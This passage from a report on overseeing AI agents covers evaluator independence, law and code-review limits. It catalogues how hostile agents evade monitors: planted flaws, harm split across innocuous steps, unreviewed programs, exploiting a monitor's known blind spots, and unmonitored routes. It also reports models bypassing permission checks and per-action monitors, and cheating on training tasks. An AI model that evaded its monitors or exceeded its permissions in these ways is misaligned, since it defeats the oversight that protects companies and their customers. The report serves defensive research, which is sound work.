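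Those sums are one reason to let the company pay. A billion dollars over five years is $200 million a year from each firm. METR, which is funded by donations, secured commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August, and that has to cover its research as well as its assessments. If every developer needs a resident team, donors may not be able to meet the cost, and it seems fair that the firms creating the risk should. Companies also pay the accountants who audit their books. Until someone sets up a fund, a test that the company doesn't pay for may not happen.

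However, an evaluator who wants the next contract has a reason to be gentle with the client. Even if the evaluator falsifies nothing, this could affect which questions it pursues or whether it calls a weakness "significant" or "minor". Accenture also has far more at stake than a fee. Under the partnership that Anthropic (2025) announced that December, the two firms set up a joint business group and planned to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on Claude. Stanciuc adds that Accenture is the largest user of Claude Code, whose automatic checks are a form of monitoring. If Accenture reported that those checks were poor, it would be criticising a tool that it uses at scale and helps its clients to adopt.

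Four weeks after the Accenture announcement, Anthropic wrote that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture does not appear to meet the second of these criteria.

METR comes closer to financial independence. It has not accepted funding from AI companies and turns down donations from employees of the leading ones, though it uses a significant amount of free model tokens from the companies. It was once open to gifts from individual lab employees, which its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, listed among the organisation's conflicting incentives.

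An evaluator that refuses a company's money can still have other ties to it. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those people. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answers no, arguing that an accountant with comparable ties would have to step aside, that METR has too few people, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has.

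METR's published reviews count against the suspicion that it only tells Anthropic what Anthropic wants to hear. In May, METR wrote in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought they had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Gyges has a stronger point about authority, because METR is at Anthropic by invitation, whereas a bank can't send its government examiner home.

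A company that has to pay for its own test can make the tester less dependent on it by fixing the fee before work starts, committing to several rounds so that no single finding puts the next contract at risk, and letting its board choose the tester instead of the team that built the monitor. A pooled fund that assigns testers to companies would reduce that dependence further. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic has set a target of 15 December for a proposal on how governments could support embedded evaluators, and that the proposal will cover funding.

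### What the law requires

The main laws on advanced models in the European Union and California do not require a company to let outsiders test how it monitors its own agents.

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk to evaluate them, including with adversarial tests. It does not specify whether the provider or an outsider must do this. The Act's preamble exempts some models that a provider uses only for internal processes, but states that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations. Any doubt about whether those obligations cover internal use comes from the Act's definition of a general-purpose model, which excludes models that a provider uses for research before placing them on the market.

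The EU's Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the Act, requires more of its signatories. They must bring in independent outside evaluators unless the model is about as safe as one already assessed, or they have searched and found nobody qualified. They must also give evaluators "appropriate" access, but Charnock and colleagues complain that the Code does not specify what this means in practice. They propose reading its three standards, "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" processes, as black-box, grey-box and white-box access, each with a matching amount of information. All of this concerns evaluations of a model, so a company could comply in full without asking a person to play a hostile agent against its monitors.

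California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, addresses internal use more directly. Large developers must publish a framework describing how they manage catastrophic risks from using their own models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of any assessments of those risks. The framework must describe the developer's approach to using third parties for testing, and the report that accompanies a new model must state how far third-party evaluators were involved. A developer may use no outside evaluators, but it must disclose that.

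Anthropic and other companies have also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, pledging to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. But an outside tester still usually needs the company's consent, which gives the company more bargaining power on all six terms.

### Reading an access statement

Most reports describe their terms in a paragraph near the start or in an appendix. If a report leaves out one of the following, it is safest to assume that the missing term favoured the company.

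- **Systems:** which monitors and teams the test covered, and which ones the company runs but left out.
- **Time and tools:** how many working days the tester had, and whether they could read the alert log and the monitor's instructions.
- **Money:** who chose the tester, who paid, and what other business the two do together.
- **Redactions:** who decided on them, whether the report marks them, and whether the tester confirms that no conclusion depends on them.
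- **Approval:** whether the company could block the report or only comment on a draft, and what changed after it commented.
- **Withdrawal:** whether anyone announced the test before it began, and whether a company could have left without public notice.

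## The kinds of attack that worked and the assumption each one broke

Attacks that look quite different often succeed for the same reason. If a red team reports a dozen successful attacks and the company patches them one at a time, it can end up with a dozen patches and the same weakness. It helps to ask which of the defence designers' assumptions were false.

| Kind of attack | What happens | Assumption that fails |
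|---|---|---|
| Subtly flawed code | A reviewer approves working code that contains a deliberate flaw. | A reviewer recognises harm on sight |
| Harm spread over ordinary-looking actions | The monitor passes every step, though together the steps do harm. | A monitor can judge each action alone |
| Outside programs brought into a command-line environment | A command passes review, but the program it starts does something nobody reviewed. | What runs is what someone reviewed |
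| Actions chosen to suit a known trusted monitor | The attacker knows what the monitor tends to let through and does only that. | Misses are random |
| Activity that never reaches a monitor | The agent does harm where nobody is looking. | The company watches everything |

Companies keep most details of attacks on their own systems confidential, so the public evidence on flawed code, spread-out harm, outside programs and known monitors comes mainly from laboratory tests. Unmonitored activity is better documented at real companies, partly because accidents also expose it.

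*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) describes monitoring as simple to put in place and highly useful, but monitors as imperfect and vulnerable to attack. Both can be true because the five assumptions usually hold when an agent is honest, but a hostile agent looks for cases where they fail.

### What each assumption saves the operator

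A reviewer might read the payment agent's fix for the double charge in ten minutes, but need four hours to work out how it behaves if the connection drops at each possible moment. For 30 fixes a week, reading takes 5 hours, while the full analysis takes 120, or about three full-time jobs. Reading also seems like enough to reviewers, because they catch crude problems, such as a line that deletes the transaction log, and seldom hear about the subtle ones they approved.

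Reviewers may dismiss a warning even when it is correct. Anthropic's automated monitors check its models' training tasks and flag faulty ones, such as tasks that a model can pass by cheating. Anthropic found that human reviewers had dismissed some of these flags as false alarms, so flawed tasks stayed in training longer than they should have. The reviewers made these mistakes even without a hostile agent trying to fool them.

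Judging each action alone saves computing power. In the payment agent's afternoon, the monitor would read 400 actions this way. If it reread the whole session before each decision, it would read 1 + 2 + … + 400 = 80,200, about 200 times as many. Engineers can reduce the computation by giving the monitor a summary of the session, but the summary has to keep the details the monitor needs.

A single action is often enough for a monitor to detect harm. Exporting last week's transactions to a public site is harmful whatever the agent did before. But a monitor that sees only one lookup of a customer's record can't distinguish an agent fixing a payment bug from one going through every customer's record in turn. The July break-in at Hugging Face, in which hundreds of agents shared the work, suggests that even a whole session may be too little to see.

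Reviewing the source code of every program an agent uses could mean reading millions of lines before the agent could start. So the monitor reviews the command, which may be a single line, and the company trusts the program that the command runs. That trust is reasonable for well-known programs from a source the company controls, but much less so if the agent can choose or supply the program, because the command may then reveal very little about what will happen. Casper and Mindermann's report lists tampering with the software supply chain among the threats to agents that conventional robustness testing does not cover.

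A company that assumes a monitor's misses are random can sum up the monitor in one number and use it to calculate an attacker's chances. Suppose a monitor flags 97% of a collection of simulated attacks, as Anthropic's did in April. If its misses are random, the chance that five attacks all get through is 0.03^5, or about one in 41 million. But the monitor might always miss one kind of attack, which makes up 3% of the collection. An attacker who has found that kind would get through all five times. The score is 97% in both cases, so the company can only tell them apart by studying the misses.

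Trusted monitors are especially exposed to this because they are weaker than the agents they watch, and a stronger model may be able to predict their verdicts even without reading their instructions. Casper and Mindermann warn that using a monitor's output as a training signal risks making the monitor less reliable, since the model can learn to satisfy it. Anthropic built a monitor for its training environments after the July incidents and modified it to avoid giving models an incentive to evade it.

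A company that believes it monitors everything avoids the work of listing every way to start an agent and keeping that list up to date. The mistake is hard to notice because an unmonitored agent, like a well-behaved one, produces no alerts. Companies also exempt some agents from monitoring on purpose. The Claude models that gained access to real systems this year were running without the usual classifiers and monitoring because they were under evaluation. On 23 July, Anthropic began the review that uncovered the first three incidents, the earliest of which dated from April.

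Anthropic had monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time, but for most it only ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards. It has not published the sample size. If a company reviews one transcript in 20, chosen at random, and four contain an incident, it has about an 81% chance (0.95^4) of missing all four.

Even a search for unmonitored activity can be incomplete. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the July review covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed a set that also had internet access. Anthropic found the missing set in August, while gathering transcripts for METR, and discovered a fourth incident in it, from January. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access selected 9.2 million for Claude to review. That review found no further incidents of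 similar or worse severity.

*AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that the summer 2026 exercise at OpenAI found several weaknesses in the company's internal monitoring. OpenAI says it has patched those that affected its production safeguards, but METR has not checked this. The exercise also estimated that only about 75% to 94% of agent traffic from OpenAI's more capable models was eligible for monitoring. These figures are best read as an upper limit on coverage, because monitors may not have reviewed all eligible traffic.

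### Laboratory tests and tests of a live system

In a laboratory test, researchers set the task, choose the monitor and usually supply the harmful aim. METR ran one such experiment in the winter of 2025–26. It gave AI agents tasks from its existing collection, along with a second task to attempt at the same time. Another model reviewed the agents' actions to flag any agent pursuing a second task. The monitor's accuracy depended on how strong the agent's model was compared with its own. METR also measured how much reading the agent's reasoning helped the monitor.

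In a laboratory, researchers can change one thing and repeat the test as often as they like. If one version of a monitor misses 300 of 1,000 harmful actions and another misses 200, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. A person testing the same two versions on a live system might manage ten attempts against each and see three misses with one and two with the other, which would barely help them choose.

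A company can't take its own miss rate from a laboratory test, because its agents do different work and its monitor has different instructions. In a typical test, researchers also give the monitor every transcript, so the test can't reveal activity that the company fails to monitor, and no one on call has to decide what an ambiguous alert means.

These differences can make a laboratory result too pessimistic or too optimistic. The company's permissions might stop an attack that worked in the laboratory, but harm may be easier to hide in a large, untidy codebase than in a short artificial task. Casper and Mindermann point out that systems which behave safely in simple, controlled settings often fail in more complex ones, and that failures involving several agents are hard to demonstrate in a laboratory.

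An AI model playing the attacker may also realise that it is in a test. Casper and Mindermann say models can now often tell, and Anthropic acknowledges in its August report that this may be more common than it believes. How much this matters depends on the purpose of the test. When METR judged whether companies' agents would attempt harm, it put little weight on artificial demonstrations of misalignment. The problem matters less when testing whether a monitor can spot a second task, because the researchers told the agent to attempt the task and don't need to know whether it would have done so otherwise.

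In a live test, attackers target the system as it actually runs, with its forgotten settings and real staff. METR ran this kind of test at Anthropic and OpenAI. Live tests are the better way to find activity that nobody monitors, and one successful attack disproves a claim that the defence stops that attack. They are a poor way to estimate how often attacks succeed, because a few people make a limited number of attempts and usually concentrate on whichever seem most promising. An unsuccessful live test is also weak evidence of safety, because red teams sometimes miss weaknesses.

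METR found that the monitoring systems in everyday use at the companies it studied had caught many instances of harmful behaviour, though the systems varied in quality. Artificial tasks can't establish that monitors have caught harmful behaviour in everyday use. But a count of what the monitors caught omits what they missed, so it can't provide a miss rate.

Some tests use a company's real monitor without testing the system around it. Anthropic corrected its April *Alignment Risk Update* three days after publishing it to clarify that a red team had attacked one key component of a monitoring system rather than the full system. Such a test can show what the component misses, but not which activity never reaches it. A reader should check which of the five assumptions a test could have broken before being reassured by a good result.

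### When one attack breaks two assumptions

Suppose the payment agent splits a security flaw across three code changes submitted in different weeks, each harmless until the other two are in place. The attack works because the reviewer judges each change alone, and because the flaw is hard to recognise even when all three are viewed together. The company could show the reviewer the changes together, hire a better reviewer, or do both. The table gives invented but plausible chances of catching the flaw.

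| | Present reviewer | Better reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Sees each change alone | 5% | 5% |
| Sees the three changes together | 30% | 90% |

A better reviewer doesn't help here without the wider view, because no single change contains the flaw. The wider view alone helps somewhat, but the attack still succeeds 70% of the time. The company needs both repairs. If it tried only the better reviewer, it might wrongly conclude that the reviewer's skill makes no difference.

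In other cases either repair would work. Suppose the agent starts an outside program that nobody has inspected, and the program sends customer records out over a connection that nobody monitors. An inspection could stop the program before it runs, or a monitor on the connection could block the transfer. If each repair works 80% of the time and they fail independently, using both stops the attack 96% of the time (1 − 0.2 × 0.2). Whether 80% is enough depends on whether the company can undo the harm. If staff don't read the connection's log until the next morning, only the inspection can protect the records.

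The accidental deletion of jobs on Anthropic's computing cluster also involved two failures: the sub-agents' permission checks were off, and the sub-agents were not monitored. The security blog ai.rud.is (2026) reports that Anthropic now has blocking controls that would very likely have stopped the agents from bypassing those checks, but that its offline monitoring still doesn't cover all employees or all use of sensitive clusters. The blocking controls alone are therefore probably enough to prevent the same accident, but they would not detect an unmonitored agent that does harm using only the permissions it is supposed to have.

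A repair can also stop one attack and still leave the company only a little safer, because an adaptive attacker will switch to another. Suppose attacks through an unmonitored route succeed 60% of the time and attacks using flawed code succeed 40% of the time. If the company closes the unmonitored route, the attacker's best chance falls to 40%. If it instead improves code review and halves the success rate of flawed code, the attacker's best chance stays at 60%.

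A company can find out which situation it is in by asking the tester to repeat each successful attack with only the first repair in place, then only the second, then both. The tester should also have time to try something new after each repair. Otherwise the company learns that it has stopped the old attack, but not what an attacker would do next.

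## Flawed code and the limits of review

People who review code for security often miss about half of the flaws, and the best AI reviewers in recent tests missed about a quarter. These rates are for accidental flaws or typical ones that researchers planted. An agent that writes a flaw on purpose can choose one that reviewers tend to miss, so a control protocol shouldn't depend on review alone to keep flawed code out.

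### What human reviewers find

In a 2013 experiment, researchers hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities of three common types. None found all seven, and the more experienced developers weren't reliably better. Developers who reported more real flaws also tended to report more false ones, so a long list of findings doesn't by itself indicate a good reviewer.

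Reviewers do much better on flaws they have seen before. *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (2021) reports an experiment in which 146 people, most of them working developers, reviewed code that failed to check its input. For 80 of them, the mistake allowed SQL injection, a well-known attack in which someone sends their own commands to a database, and 52 (65%) found it. The other 66 had a mistake with the same root cause that was not linked to a well-known attack, and 14 (21%) found it. The researchers then told everyone who had missed the flaw that the code contained a vulnerability, but 15 of the 80 and 45 of the 66 still didn't find it.

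*Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022) tested whether instructions and checklists help reviewers find flaws. The 150 participants reviewed 160 lines of code for registering users of a website. The code had two planted flaws: it wrote passwords to an error log, and it protected stored passwords with MD5, an outdated method that attackers can break quickly.

| What the reviewers received | Reviewers | Found the logged passwords | Found the outdated method |
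|---|---|---|---|
| No mention of security | 33 | 3% | 21% |
| A request to look for security problems | 41 | 46% | 61% |
| The request and a 22-item checklist | 35 | 46% | 57% |
| The request and a seven-item checklist written for this code | 41 | 46% | 68% |

The request made by far the biggest difference. Averaged over the two flaws, the share of reviewers who found them rose from 12% to 54%, or about four and a half times. Braz and colleagues describe detection as eight times as likely because they report a ratio of odds. The checklists added no statistically significant improvement, even though both had items that pointed to the two flaws. Many reviewers who missed the outdated method said they lacked the knowledge to recognise it, and a checklist may not make up for that. Two security engineers who tried the task beforehand found both flaws.

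The participants were volunteers with little at stake, and reviewers who know their own company's code may do better. But real changes are often longer and less self-contained than the test code.

At work, a reviewer may not be thinking about security. Three of the uninstructed participants told Braz and colleagues that finding the outdated method wasn't their responsibility. *Influences of developers perspectives on their engagement with security in code*, an experiment with 124 freelance developers, found that their attention to security during review came and went. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) describes 14 sessions in which developers wrote code with AI assistants. Only two of the developers noticed security problems that the task hadn't mentioned. The others either didn't check or were happy with code that still had vulnerabilities. An operator who relies on human review should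 find out what the reviewers think they are looking for, since changing that takes almost no effort.

### AI reviewers on accidental flaws

AI reviewers have improved quickly. *GitHub's Copilot Code Review* (Amro and Alalfi, 2025) found that Copilot's widely available review tool often missed serious and common flaws, including SQL injection, and commented mostly on minor matters such as style and typos.

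In *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested eight AI models as reviewers on 265 real code changes that had introduced a security flaw into nine widely used projects, including Firefox and OpenSSL. Each model received the change, its description and the surrounding code, and earned credit only if it explained the actual flaw. The models found between 32.5% and 78.1% of the flaws, and four of them were statistically tied at about three in four. Under the same conditions, OpenAI's GPT-6 sol found 58 flaws that the older GPT-5.6 sol missed, and missed four that the older model found.

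Detection rates can be lower on a company's own code. *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth* (Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri, 2026) tested three models on 40 changes that had introduced confirmed flaws at Airbnb. GPT-5.5 found 52.5%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 32.5% and Claude Opus 4.7 found 17.5%. These models were older than the leaders in Yang and colleagues' test, and with only 40 cases, GPT-5.5's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 37% to 67%. The models were also instructed to prefer missing a theoretical problem to raising a false alarm, which probably lowered the results. In a separate test, Sonnet 4.6 was instructed to audit existing code thoroughly and found 71% of 49 known flaws.

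A reviewer can also object to a harmful change for the wrong reason. In 68% of the misses in Yang and colleagues' test, the model commented on a file that contained the flaw but described a different problem. *From Verdict to Diagnosis* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that CodeRabbit, a commercial AI reviewer, blocked 24 of 31 vulnerable changes but identified the actual vulnerability in only 16. When a reviewer blocks a change for the wrong reason, an agent could fix the reported problem and resubmit the change with the real flaw still in it. A company that counts all blocks as successes would include these.

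Neither Yang and colleagues nor the Airbnb researchers measured false alarms, so we can't tell from their figures how many would come with a high catch rate. Chen and colleagues did measure them for a reviewer they built, which wrongly blocked four or five of 50 harmless changes, depending on the model it used. More thorough review also produces more findings to read. When Yang and colleagues ran Claude Opus 5.5 inside a security-review system from Anthropic, it found 81.5% of the flaws instead of 73.8%, but the average number of findings per change rose from 2.5 to 8.4.

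### Why a deliberate flaw is harder to judge

Suppose the payment agent's fix leaves out a check, so that one customer can open another customer's receipts. The code is the same whether the agent forgot the check or left it out on purpose. Chen and colleagues assume that a reviewer cannot infer the author's intent and can only judge whether the code is safe. That is often harder than monitoring commands. A command that exports customer records to a public site is plainly out of place in a bug fix, but code that looks up a receipt is expected there, even when it lacks a check.

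Many of the flaws that programmers introduce by accident are easy to find, and a hostile author can leave those out. The eight models in Yang and colleagues' test together found 242 of the 265 flaws (91%), and all of them missed the other 23. If a hostile author could write only flaws like those 23, the combined catch rate would fall to zero. No author could choose that precisely, but even a rough idea of what reviewers miss would help. None of these tests used flaws that a hostile author had chosen, so their results are best read as optimistic about how well review would catch a hostile agent's flaws.

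An honest author's description and comments also help the reviewer understand a change, while a hostile author can use them to suggest that a check exists somewhere else. Some AI reviewers accept weak reassurance even when the code is honest. Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri found cases in which Sonnet 4.6 noticed a suspicious pattern, saw a plausible safeguard nearby and stopped without confirming that it covered the suspicious code. A company can hide the agent's summary from the reviewer, as Claude Code's auto mode does with the agent's commentary, and require the reviewer to find every safeguard it relies on.

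Because a deliberate flaw looks like a mistake, catching one may not stop the agent. A company might shut down an agent that tries to export customer records, but it probably wouldn't do so over one bug. The agent would get a review comment, correct the code and keep working, with more chances to insert flaws. If review has an independent 80% chance of catching each flaw, the chance that at least one of five gets through is 1 − 0.8^5, or about 67%.

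Keeping a count of serious flaws for each agent and model would help. If 1% of comparable changes contain a serious flaw, 200 changes should contain about two. If reviewers find seven in 200 changes by one agent, somebody should investigate, because a count that high would occur by chance less than 0.5% of the time. The count can't prove intent, since the agent may just be bad at the task, and it can't expose an agent that plants a single flaw and waits.

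### The XZ Utils backdoor

In the best-known recent case of a deliberate flaw in widely used software, a person, not an AI agent, put the flaw in XZ Utils, a free data-compression tool for Linux. According to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026), nearly 30,000 software packages in the Debian and Ubuntu versions of Linux used the tool.

In late 2021, a contributor using the name Jia Tan began sending the project small fixes and improvements. *Towards Socio-Technical Topology-Aware Adaptive Threat Detection in Software Supply Chains* (2025) counts more than 500 patches from Jia Tan across several projects, and the early ones appear to have been legitimate. Meanwhile, the lead maintainer, Lasse Collin, came under sustained pressure on the project's mailing list. The timeline in *Wolves in the Repository* (2025) includes calls for more maintainers in May and June 2022.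 Jia Tan gradually took on more of the project's management. On 24 February 2024, the project released a version containing a backdoor, a hidden way into computers that ran it, and it released a second backdoored version on 9 March.

Andres Freund, a software developer, found the backdoor by tracing two other problems to XZ Utils. Freund (2024), in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, wrote that over several weeks logins had been using a lot of processing power and a tool that checks programs for memory errors had been giving warnings. Debian and Red Hat, which distribute Linux, learned of the backdoor on 28 March, 33 days after the first release, and Freund published the finding the next day. By then the Fedora version of Linux had included it.

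Review gave little protection because the attacker had become one of the project's trusted reviewers. Hundreds of good patches didn't show that the next one was safe, since someone planning an attack would have submitted good patches too. A company should be at least as careful about trusting an AI agent's record. An agent could make 500 harmless changes in days, and they would be weak evidence that a change it stood to gain from was also harmless.

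The discovery also depended on luck. The backdoor could have spread much further if it hadn't slowed logins, or if Freund had ignored the delay. A company can rely less on luck by automatically comparing a program's speed, memory use and network connections before and after each change, and having someone explain any unexpected difference. But this wouldn't reveal the missing check in the payment agent's fix, which causes no symptoms until someone exploits it.

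AI review might have helped catch the attack on the XZ library. In *Binary Diff Summarization using Large Language Models* (2025), two OpenAI models summarised the differences between a clean version of the library and a compromised one, then judged whether the summaries described something malicious. GPT-5 recognised the attack both from its own summaries and from those of the smaller GPT-5 mini, but GPT-5 mini judged its own summaries harmless. This is one case, and the researchers already knew which versions to compare. It is still a warning for companies that use weaker models as trusted monitors, because such a model can describe the evidence correctly and draw the wrong conclusion.

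### How much extra reviewers add

*Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* proposes that several parties review important software, so that nobody has to trust a single maintainer. How much this helps depends on whether the reviewers miss different flaws.

Suppose three reviewers each find 40% of flaws. If their misses are independent, the chance that all three miss a given flaw is 0.6^3, or about 22%, so together they catch about 78%. If they all miss the same flaws, they catch only 40%, and the second and third reviewers add nothing.

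Three reviewers together can find far fewer than 78% of the flaws even if they have nothing in common, because some flaws are hard for everyone. Suppose each reviewer finds 80% of the easier half of the flaws and none of the harder half. Each finds 40% overall, but the three together find only 0.5 × (1 − 0.2^3), or about 50%. A hostile author who uses only flaws from the harder half gets past all of them.

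The results from Yang and colleagues fall between the two extremes. The three leading models, each from a different company, together found 89.8% of the flaws, compared with 78.1% for the best one alone. If their misses had been independent, they would have found 98.7%. All three missed 27 flaws, whereas independence predicts three or four. The other five models found only four of those 27. That left 23 flaws that all eight models missed, whereas multiplying their miss rates predicts about 0.05. Yang and colleagues can't say how much of this overlap comes from hard flaws, strict or mistaken scoring, or blind spots that the models share because they learned from similar data.

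Models do share mistakes in other kinds of work. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Pairs from the same company agreed more often. So did pairs of more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Multiple-choice questions differ greatly from code review, but the result suggests that using the two best models from different companies doesn't guarantee independent reviews.

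Reviewers that all run on one model are likely to be closer to the 40% figure than a mixed group would be. They have the same training, so if one misses a kind of flaw, the others probably will too. If the agent that wrote the code also runs on that model, it may introduce mistakes that none of its reviewers can detect, even without hostile intent.

The catch rate also depends on the rule for combining verdicts. If a company blocks a change only when at least two of the three independent reviewers object, the catch rate falls to 35%, lower than with one reviewer. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found a similar effect on legal questions. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, although at least one model was right on 98.4%. Letting any one reviewer block a change avoids this drop but gives people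 more alarms to check. If each of three independent reviewers wrongly blocks 10% of harmless changes, together they block 27%.

A company can measure the overlap directly by planting, say, 100 flaws and recording who finds which. If two reviewers find 40 each and 16 of those are the same, their misses look independent, and together they find 64. If 36 are the same, they find only 44 together, so the second reviewer adds just four. A person and an AI model may well overlap less than two AI models do, but this is worth checking before a company relies on it.

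### Designing for flaws that get through

Review can remove many accidental flaws and the cruder deliberate ones. But a company can't safely assume any catch rate for carefully chosen flaws, so the protocol should limit the damage when a reviewer approves one.

Asking agents for smaller changes helps reviewers less than one might expect. All eight models in Yang and colleagues' test found a smaller share of the flaws in changes that touched more than five files, but the number of changed lines made little difference. The number of files needed to understand the flaw mattered more. The models found about 70% of flaws that involved one file and under 40% of those that involved five or more. CodeRabbit identified 16 of 24 flaws when the evidence was in the files that the change touched, and none of seven when it was elsewhere. Splitting a change doesn't reduce the number of files needed to understand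 a flaw, and small changes can make a reviewer careless. On 12 of Airbnb's 40 changes, most of them small, Opus 4.7 opened no files and reported nothing. A company that asks agents for smaller changes should therefore also require reviewers to read the surrounding code.

**Tests by someone else.** Chen and colleagues point out that tests written by the code's author may repeat the assumption that makes the code unsafe. If the payment agent assumes that customers only ever request their own receipts, its tests will cover only those requests, and they will all pass. Someone who writes tests from the engineer's request, without seeing the fix, is more likely to try a receipt that belongs to another customer. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, concludes that AI-written tests can run and pass but detect faults less well than human-written ones. For sensitive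 code, a person should at least write down what must never happen and check that the tests cover it.

Some code is sensitive enough to have two authors write it independently, such as the code that decides who may see a customer's records. The second author works from the same specification without seeing the first version. The company then runs both versions on the same inputs, and a person examines every disagreement. This exposes a flaw in one version if the inputs trigger it and the other version doesn't share it, so the second author shouldn't be a copy of the model that wrote the first. Writing all code twice would be too expensive, but a company can afford it for a few hundred lines of access rules.

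If the receipt code can read all of the company's two million customer records, a single missed flaw could expose all of them at once. The company can prevent this by giving the code access only to the logged-in customer's records. The missing check then no longer matters, because the database rejects requests for anyone else's records.

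## Harm spread over many ordinary-looking actions

A monitor that scores actions one at a time can judge every action correctly and still miss the harm. If the payment agent looks up a customer unrelated to the double charge, the monitor is right to allow it, because honest agents do this too, perhaps to compare a broken account with a working one. But after 2,000 such lookups the agent has 2,000 customers' details, and the scores never rose because the monitor judged each lookup without considering the earlier ones.

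OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a model built to work alone for long periods got past checks on individual actions by taking steps that could each look acceptable. OpenAI paused internal use and added a monitor that reads the whole run and can pause it. When OpenAI then replayed a small set of earlier incidents, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. This is fairly weak evidence because OpenAI built the safeguards in response to incidents like these.

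A monitor that reads everything still has to decide when many small signs add up to enough evidence of harm. Statisticians worked out how to do this long before AI agents existed.

### How weak evidence adds up

The likelihood ratio measures how strongly a piece of evidence favours one explanation over another. Here, it is the probability of the evidence if the agent is hostile, divided by its probability if the agent is honest. A ratio of 1 favours neither explanation. If unneeded lookups make up 13% of a hostile agent's actions and 10% of an honest agent's, each such lookup has a ratio of 1.3.

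The ratios of independent pieces of evidence multiply. Twenty unneeded lookups, each with a ratio of 1.3, give 1.3^20, or about 190, so a hostile agent is about 190 times as likely as an honest one to produce this record. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the agent is hostile equal this ratio times the odds before anyone saw the evidence. If the earlier odds were 1 in 10,000, the new odds are 190 in 10,000, a probability of about 1.9%, so about 53 of every 54 sessions with such a record would be honest.

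No practical threshold on single actions could have caught this. One lookup raises the probability from 0.010% to 0.013%, and a monitor that flagged actions at that level would flag a tenth of honest agents' actions.

The threshold for the running total should depend on what the alarm triggers. Suppose that catching a hostile session saves $10,000 on average, reading a session costs $30 of somebody's time, and stopping the agent costs $500 in lost work. Reading is then worthwhile once the probability that the session is hostile passes 0.3%, which takes 13 lookups, and stopping is worthwhile once it passes 5%, which takes 24. After 20 lookups, someone should read the session while the agent carries on, unless its next action is irreversible. It takes 36 lookups before the agent is more likely hostile than honest.

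These figures depend heavily on the ratio of 1.3. After twenty lookups, the probability would be 0.4% if the true ratio were 1.2 and 7.7% if it were 1.4. A company can use its own logs to count how often honest agents make unneeded lookups, but it will probably need a red team to supply the hostile sessions. Telling a 13% rate from a 10% rate with any confidence takes roughly 1,800 honest actions and as many hostile ones, so testers should hand over complete logs of their sessions, including the uneventful parts.

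Each action that is not an unneeded lookup is also evidence, with a ratio of 0.87/0.90, or about 0.97, which slightly favours honesty. A monitor that leaves these actions out will judge every honest agent hostile if it works for long enough. In an afternoon of 400 actions, an honest agent makes about 40 unneeded lookups. Those alone give a combined ratio of 1.3^40, or about 36,000, enough to make the agent look more likely hostile than not. Including the other 360 actions lowers the combined ratio to about 0.18, which correctly favours honesty.

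#### When the signs are not independent

An honest agent may have one reason for all twenty lookups, such as a request from the engineer to check whether other customers had the same problem. In that case, we learn something from the first lookup but almost nothing new from the other nineteen.

A correction for correlated signs replaces the number of signs, *n*, with *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*), where *r* is the correlation between any two of them. It is exact when the signs are equally strong, follow a bell curve, and have the same correlation in honest and hostile sessions. Otherwise it is a rough guide. The table applies it to the twenty lookups.

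| Correlation between signs | Equivalent number of independent signs | Combined ratio | Probability that the agent is hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 190 | 1.9% |
| 0.05 | 10.3 | 15 | 0.15% |
| 0.1 | 6.9 | 6.1 | 0.06% |
| 0.3 | 3.0 | 2.2 | 0.02% |
| 1 | 1 | 1.3 | 0.013% |

Even a correlation of 0.05 between lookups, which would be hard to notice in the logs, removes more than nine-tenths of the apparent evidence. At a correlation of 0.1, no number of lookups provides more evidence than ten independent ones, so the probability never exceeds 0.14%, however long the agent continues.

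A company can avoid most of this error by grouping actions that share a cause and counting each group once. Comparing whole sessions instead of multiplying is slower but better. If 1 in 500 honest sessions contains twenty or more unneeded lookups, and 1 in 10 of the red team's sessions does, then a red-team session is 50 times as likely as an honest one to reach that count, however the lookups are correlated.

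### Deciding while the agent is still working

Abraham Wald, a statistician, developed the sequential probability ratio test during the Second World War for inspecting batches of goods. A monitor using the test on an agent multiplies the likelihood ratios as evidence arrives. It stops and condemns the agent if the product rises to roughly (1 − *b*)/*a*, or stops and clears the agent if the product falls to roughly *b*/(1 − *a*), where *a* is the acceptable chance of condemning an honest agent and *b* is the acceptable chance of clearing a hostile one. With *a* at 1% and *b* at 10%, the limits are 90 and about 0.10.

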